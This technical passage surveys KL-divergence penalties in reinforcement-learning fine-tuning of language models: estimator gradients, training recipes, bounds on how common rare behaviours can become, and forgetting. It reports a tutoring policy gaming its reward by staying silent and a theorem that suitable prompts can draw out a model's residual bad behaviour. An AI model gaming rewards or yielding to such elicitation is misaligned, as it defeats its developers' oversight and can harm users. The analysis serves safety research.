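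An unbiased estimator of the KL divergence can still give the wrong gradient, depending on how the software uses it. The software can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it with the samples held fixed. The correct gradient of the KL divergence is the average of $\log\rho\,\nabla\log\pi$. Putting $k_1$ in the reward gives this gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that putting $k_1$ in the loss amounts to no penalty, because its gradient averages to zero and adds only noise. In the loss, $k_2$ gives the correct gradient even though its value is biased.

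*SeRL* (2025) notes that GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss, while RLOO puts $k_1$ in the reward. Differentiating $k_3$ gives a gradient weight of $1 - 1/\rho$ instead of $\log\rho$.

| $\rho$ | Correct weight | Weight from $k_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 1/1,000 | −6.9 | −999 |

The two agree near the reference model. Further away, $k_3$ does little to stop a response from becoming far more likely. If we treat the whole response as one action, the average gradient of $k_3$ is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. In the three-response example at $\beta = 1$, training with this gradient would settle at probabilities of 0.228, 0.120 and 0.652, which is 1.33 nats from the reference model, while the intended optimum is 0.68 nats away.

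With exact gradients, the wrong penalty would have the one advantage of counteracting coverage collapse. As a response's probability approaches zero, the penalty pushes it back up with a strength proportional to the response's reference probability rather than its current one. But a finite batch rarely contains such a response, and when it does, the response's weight is enormous.

*Reinforcement Learning* credits the finding about biased gradients to Tang and Munos (2025). *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still has this problem. It recommends putting $k_1$ in the reward. In the studies it cites, this did much better than putting $k_3$ in the loss on tasks outside the training domain.

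Reusing old samples adds another error. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that when responses come from an earlier policy and are not reweighted, even $k_2$ in the loss gives a biased gradient, though its bias is generally smaller than that of $k_1$ or $k_3$. In a small test by Tang, Cohen and colleagues, where every response came from the reference model, the KL-penalised policy gradient did not converge to the optimum, but their squared loss did. At the optimum, $r - \beta\log\rho$ is the same for every response, so they minimise its variance. The solution is the same for any sampling policy that can produce every response.

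### What published recipes do

Developers disagree about whether the penalty should use a fixed reference, according to the survey of training recipes by Huang, Jiang and colleagues. InstructGPT in 2022 and Tulu 3, an open model from 2024, kept the reference fixed, but several later recipes change it during training. DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's ProRL, both from 2025, reset it periodically, as do OAPL and KARL, both from 2026. Kimi K1.5 and K2 use the current policy as the reference in their squared loss, and EMA Policy Gradient, also from 2026, uses a moving average of past weights. The ProRL team introduced resets after finding that a penalty towards a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow learning.

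Other recipes from 2025 have no KL penalty, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which train models to reason, and the recipe for the open model OLMo 3. Dropping the penalty is less risky when a program checks the answers, because there is no learned reward model to exploit. Without the penalty, the formula for the KL-penalised optimum no longer describes the target of training. If every correct answer earns the same reward, any policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, and the training process determines which one emerges.

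Even the recipes that reset the reference differ from the theory, which requires solving each round accurately. Training runs commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch. Huang, Jiang and colleagues suggest tuning the number of steps, the batch size and the clipping range together with the penalty. They leave open whether clipping can prevent coverage collapse without a KL penalty.

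## What closeness to the reference model guarantees about behaviour

A small KL divergence from the reference model limits how common a rare behaviour can become, but the limit is loose, and it applies to an average over the training prompts. Developers who keep a KL penalty often expect a stronger guarantee, that the trained model will behave much like the reference model.

### How common a rare behaviour can become

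Take any behaviour that one can recognise in a response, such as insulting the user. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model shows it and $q$ the probability that the new policy does. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives an exact split of the KL divergence for the set of successful responses, and the split works for any set:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,D^{+} + (1-q)\,D^{-}.$$

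Here $D^{+}$ is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over responses that show the behaviour, and $D^{-}$ is the same for all other responses. Neither is negative, so we can drop both. We can also drop $(1-q)\log\frac{1}{1-p}$, which is never negative, and $q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)$ is at least $-\log 2$. What remains gives

$$q \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log 2}{\log(1/p)}.$$

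For $p = 0.0001$ and a distance of one nat, the bound is $1.69/9.21$, or 18%. It holds for every policy at that distance, whatever the reward or training method. The first two terms of the split give the exact limit, 15.5%, which a policy reaches by making every response that shows the behaviour more likely by the same factor.

| KL divergence (nats) | Reference shows it once in 100 | Once in 10,000 | Once in a million |
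|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 36% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 62% | 41% |

Rarity in the reference model gives little protection, because the limit depends on the logarithm of $p$. To keep the one-in-10,000 behaviour below 1% by this argument alone, a developer would have to stay within 0.036 nats of the reference model. The table shows only what the divergence permits. Training will push a behaviour towards the limit only if the reward favours it, for instance because the reward model overrates it.

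### How far an unwanted behaviour can shrink

The exact optimum of the penalised problem, the tilted distribution, also has a limit in the other direction. If rewards span a range $R = r_{\max} - r_{\min}$, then $Z$ is at most $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, so

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \ge e^{-R/\beta}.$$

A behaviour with reference probability $p$ therefore keeps a probability of at least $p\,e^{-R/\beta}$.

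Suppose the reference model gives harmful responses 1% of the time, and the reward is 0 for these and 4 for all others. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal model gives about 185 harmful responses in a million. At $\beta = 0.5$ it gives about 3 in a million, and at $\beta = 0.1$ so few that nobody would ever see one. They never disappear because the log ratio of a response's probability to its probability under the reference model goes to minus infinity as the former goes to zero. Raising the probability slightly above zero then reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the expected reward.

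A policy that never gives the harmful responses, and otherwise matches the reference model, is nevertheless only 0.01 nats away from it. Removing these responses from the optimum at $\beta = 1$ lowers the penalised objective by just 0.000185. The limit thus applies only to the exact optimum, and policies with almost the same objective value can violate it. The calculation also assumes that harmful responses receive lower reward. If they receive the same reward as the others, the optimum gives them 1% of the time at every $\beta$.

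### An average over prompts

Training software averages the KL divergence over the training prompts. The upper bound on $q$ still holds if $p$ and $q$ are averages over the same prompts, but the behaviour may be concentrated on a few of them. Suppose the reference model shows a behaviour once in 10,000 responses to every prompt. A policy that always shows it on a tenth of the prompts, and copies the reference model on the rest, has an average divergence of 0.92 nats. If the policy always shows it only on a topic that makes up one prompt in a thousand, the average is 0.009 nats, which a developer could easily miss in noisy measurements.

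A penalty is stricter than a budget here, provided training reaches the exact optimum, which is a separate tilted distribution for each prompt. Always showing the behaviour on the rare topic then incurs a penalty of $9.2\beta$ per response on that topic, however rare the topic is.

Neither limit covers prompts that training never used. A policy could have zero measured divergence from the reference model on every training prompt and still do anything on other prompts. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so its behaviour on new prompts is related to its behaviour on the training prompts, but the KL divergence on the training prompts does not bound the divergence on new ones.

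If the prompts in use differ from the training prompts only in frequency, and no kind of prompt is more than $M$ times as common in use as in training, the average divergence in use is at most $M$ times the training value. For a topic that grows from 0.1% of prompts to 10%, $M$ is 100. Tang and colleagues similarly bound the square root of the coverage coefficient, the factor that multiplies the reward model's error, by one factor for the change in prompts times another for the change in policy. In this example the prompt factor is 3.3. The policy factor is the largest value over all prompts, so a small average does not bound it.

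### Whole responses and single tokens

Many papers report the KL divergence as an average per token, which looks much smaller than the total for a whole response. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics with a wide range of settings and found that most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token. A divergence of 0.3 nats per token would add up to 60 nats over a 200-token response, which is enough for a policy to show, in every response, a behaviour that the reference model shows once in $10^{26}$ responses. Even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, the last row of the table.

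A policy's entire KL divergence from the reference model can also come from the first word. Suppose the reference model begins one response in a thousand with a certain word, and after that word continues in an unwanted way. A policy that always begins with the word and then copies the reference model has a divergence of 6.9 nats. Over 500 tokens this averages 0.014 nats per token, and a longer response would lower the average further without changing the behaviour.

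*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that showed this pattern. A policy based on the language model Mixtral played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its design kept each 256-token conversation within 10 or 20 nats of the base model. The policy learned to say nothing for much of the conversation, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Most of its divergence from the base model came from the first few silences, after which the base model also gave silence a high probability. GPT-3.5 rated the 20-nat policy's transcripts above the base model's in only 11% of comparisons, and the 10-nat policy's in 15%.

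When the researchers made the conversations longer but kept the total divergence budget the same, the divergence per token fell. Even so, empty replies stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. The researchers recommend that developers monitor the total divergence. The experiment used one task, six trained policies and a reward that was easy to exploit.

### Close to a model of people, or close to people

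The reference model only approximates the people whose text it learned from. Suppose those people never take a certain action, but the model, because of its uncertainty, gives it a probability of 0.5%. A policy identical to the model also takes the action 0.5% of the time, so its KL divergence from the people is infinite even though its divergence from the model is zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal predictor, which combines every computable explanation of the people's past actions and weights shorter ones more heavily. When something unprecedented happens, past data cannot rule out that the people would now switch to some simple new policy, so the predictor must assign that policy some probability. A policy that maximises the reward almost perfectly can exploit this. Its total KL divergence from the predictor depends on the length of the program needed to describe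 the reward, the event and one further number, however long the policy then runs. More training data helps only indirectly, by making the next unprecedented event harder to describe, and this difficulty grows extremely slowly.

No language model is an ideal predictor, and the researchers say their experiment does not directly validate the theorem. It does show a policy amplifying a simple behaviour that the base model had not ruled out. They propose a reference model that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of people's behaviour, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, limiting the policy's KL divergence from this model is at least as strict as setting the same limit on its divergence from the people themselves. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such a model.

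### Behaviours that keep some probability

If alignment leaves an unwanted behaviour with a small probability, a user may still be able to bring it out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a prompt that does so always exists. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture, with weight $\alpha$ on an ill-behaved component and $1-\alpha$ on a well-behaved one. They assume that the ill-behaved component's average score stays at or below a negative number $\gamma$ after every prompt. They also assume that its text remains distinguishable from the other component's, by at least $k$ nats per sentence on average. Then some prompt of about

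$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score within $\varepsilon$ of $\gamma$, or below it.

The reason is Bayesian updating. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component raises the log odds of that component by at least $k$ on average, so enough of them can overcome any nonzero starting weight $\alpha$, however small. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $k$ between 5 and 20. If $\log(1/\alpha) = 20$, $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, three sentences are enough. Making $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller adds only 0.7 of a sentence, and choosing the best of 100 responses adds about half a sentence. The required prompt therefore lengthens only slowly as a smaller $\beta$ suppresses the behaviour further.

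The paper's abstract extends the conclusion, within its framework, to any behaviour with a non-zero probability. This depends heavily on the theorem's assumptions, though. Suppose a model writes a bad sentence once in a million sentences, independently of everything before it. No prompt can make this behaviour more common, even though its probability is non-zero, because the model has no component that stays bad. Similarly, training might teach a model to refuse whenever the earlier text looks malicious, and then no component would be ill-behaved after every prompt. The theorem also concerns a model with fixed weights and no outside control. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could serve as a safeguard, and point to methods that intervene while the model is running.

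They tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model. Since nobody can extract the components of a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. Text from this copy made the chat model misbehave after about as many sentences as the theory predicted, and an aligning instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. The estimated $k$ was five times smaller for the model before alignment training. They conjecture that alignment may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

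### Does a small KL divergence preserve abilities?

Suppose a benchmark scores each response between 0 and 1. If the new policy is on average $\kappa$ nats from the reference model on the benchmark's own prompts, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average score to $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. At 0.02 nats the score can change by at most 10 percentage points, and from 2 nats on the bound guarantees nothing. *TMS* (2026) proves a version that is looser by a factor of two. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, write the bound in terms of the average divergence per token, so it grows with the square root of the response length. For 500-token responses, guaranteeing a change of at most 10 points requires an average of at most 0.00004 nats per token.

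These bounds depend on the divergence on prompts that test the old ability, but the divergence is measured during training on prompts from the new task. Only experiments can establish a link between the two divergences.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report such a link in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty), and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Across dozens of runs with different settings, reinforcement learning improved the new task and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with large drops on the benchmarks.

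To find out why, the researchers used a problem small enough to train a network on to convergence. A three-layer network learned to classify pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The best predictor of forgetting was $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ on the digit task, which explained 96% of the variation with a quadratic fit. The usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ explained 71%. When the researchers chose the digit labels to be as close as possible to the original network's answers, supervised training caused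 even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

They argue that reinforcement learning finds a nearby solution because it trains on the model's own responses. They support this with a theorem that, for right-or-wrong rewards, policy gradients converge to the correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof requires each update to fit the reweighted distribution almost exactly, but training takes small gradient steps. For example, if two right answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and a vast number of wrong ones share the rest, the closest correct policy keeps the 2 to 1 ratio and is 1.20 nats away. By the calculation in the previous section, small steps instead push almost all the probability onto the more likely right answer, which is 1.61 nats away. The theorem therefore does not explain the experiments, although the measured divergences were smaller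 under reinforcement learning.

### Evidence against the link

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, GRPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 60 points with no loss on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by 26 points and lost 36 points on other tasks. But KL divergence was a weaker predictor of forgetting in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 across two small models, three tasks and three methods. The table shows some of the exceptions. "Own answers" means supervised fine-tuning on the original model's correct responses, and "other answers" means supervised fine-tuning on those of a larger model.

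| Model, training task and method | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ | Loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge, own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge, other answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown, GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different tasks, since each divergence is measured on a different set of prompts. But the two middle rows use the same model and task, and the one with the larger divergence has the smaller loss.

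Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty. The balance between gain and loss was similar in every case except Llama models trained to follow instructions. They conclude that the benefit comes from training on the model's own current responses. Supervised fine-tuning on responses sampled afresh at the start of each pass through the data also caused little forgetting.

Other papers explain the same gap differently. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple one-token model that supervised fine-tuning can disturb earlier predictions merely by fitting the style of correct examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that an objective based on the usual KL direction keeps the right amount of probability on old behaviour, but the objective's target distribution already contains that behaviour. *ARMOR* (2026)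 stresses that the usual penalty does not penalise a policy for abandoning valid responses, and found that it was not enough to keep training both stable and improving.

Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget earlier tasks. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose tasks less likely to have appeared in pretraining, because older benchmarks can understate forgetting. The models lost much of what they had learned on earlier tasks under both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent this, and it slowed learning on new tasks. Luo and colleagues argue that divergence on the current task approximates divergence on earlier tasks only when the tasks are similar. Since the earlier data are often unavailable, their method discourages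 changes to the weights that moved most during earlier training. They report that it reduced forgetting at three model sizes.
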